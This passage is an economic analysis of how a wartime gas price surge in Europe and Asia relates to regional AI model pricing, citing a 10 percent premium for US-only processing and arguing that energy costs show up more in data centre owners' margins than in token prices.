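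The size of the gap between American gas prices and those in Europe and Asia depends on the dates compared. EIA found that American gas was 9 percent cheaper in late April than before the closure. In July, the IMF put the rise in gas prices since the start of the war at about 50 percent in Asia, 25 percent in Europe and 10 percent in the United States. The IMF's comparison runs further into the year, when demand for air conditioning rises, but the American summer price was still lower than in 2025. By October, European and Asian prices had risen to about two and a half times their pre-war level.

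Customers pay more to have their requests processed in the United States. In June, Anthropic charged 10 percent more than its standard price for Fable 5 when a customer required American processing. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8.80 per million input tokens in Amazon's northern Virginia region, compared with $8.00 if Amazon could process the request anywhere, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The premium was again 10 percent, even though the price of European gas had roughly doubled since the spring.

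The premium shows that local energy costs don't determine what customers pay in each region. Electricity is such a small part of the token price that even free power in Virginia would not offset a 10 percent premium. The premium probably reflects lost flexibility, because a company that can send a request anywhere can use whichever chips are idle.

But the comparison can't show that expensive gas had no effect. The standard price covers requests processed in many countries, so any extra cost in Europe would be spread over all customers. Chip rents have a similar problem. An owner in Singapore can't charge much more than one in Texas if customers can move their work, so a higher power bill in Singapore would reduce the owner's profit without changing the rent.

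The effect of the energy price surge should therefore be easier to find in data centre owners' margins than in AI prices. Equinix's accounts for 2027 will be a better test than its accounts for 2026, because before the war began it had fixed the price of a smaller share of its power for 2027.
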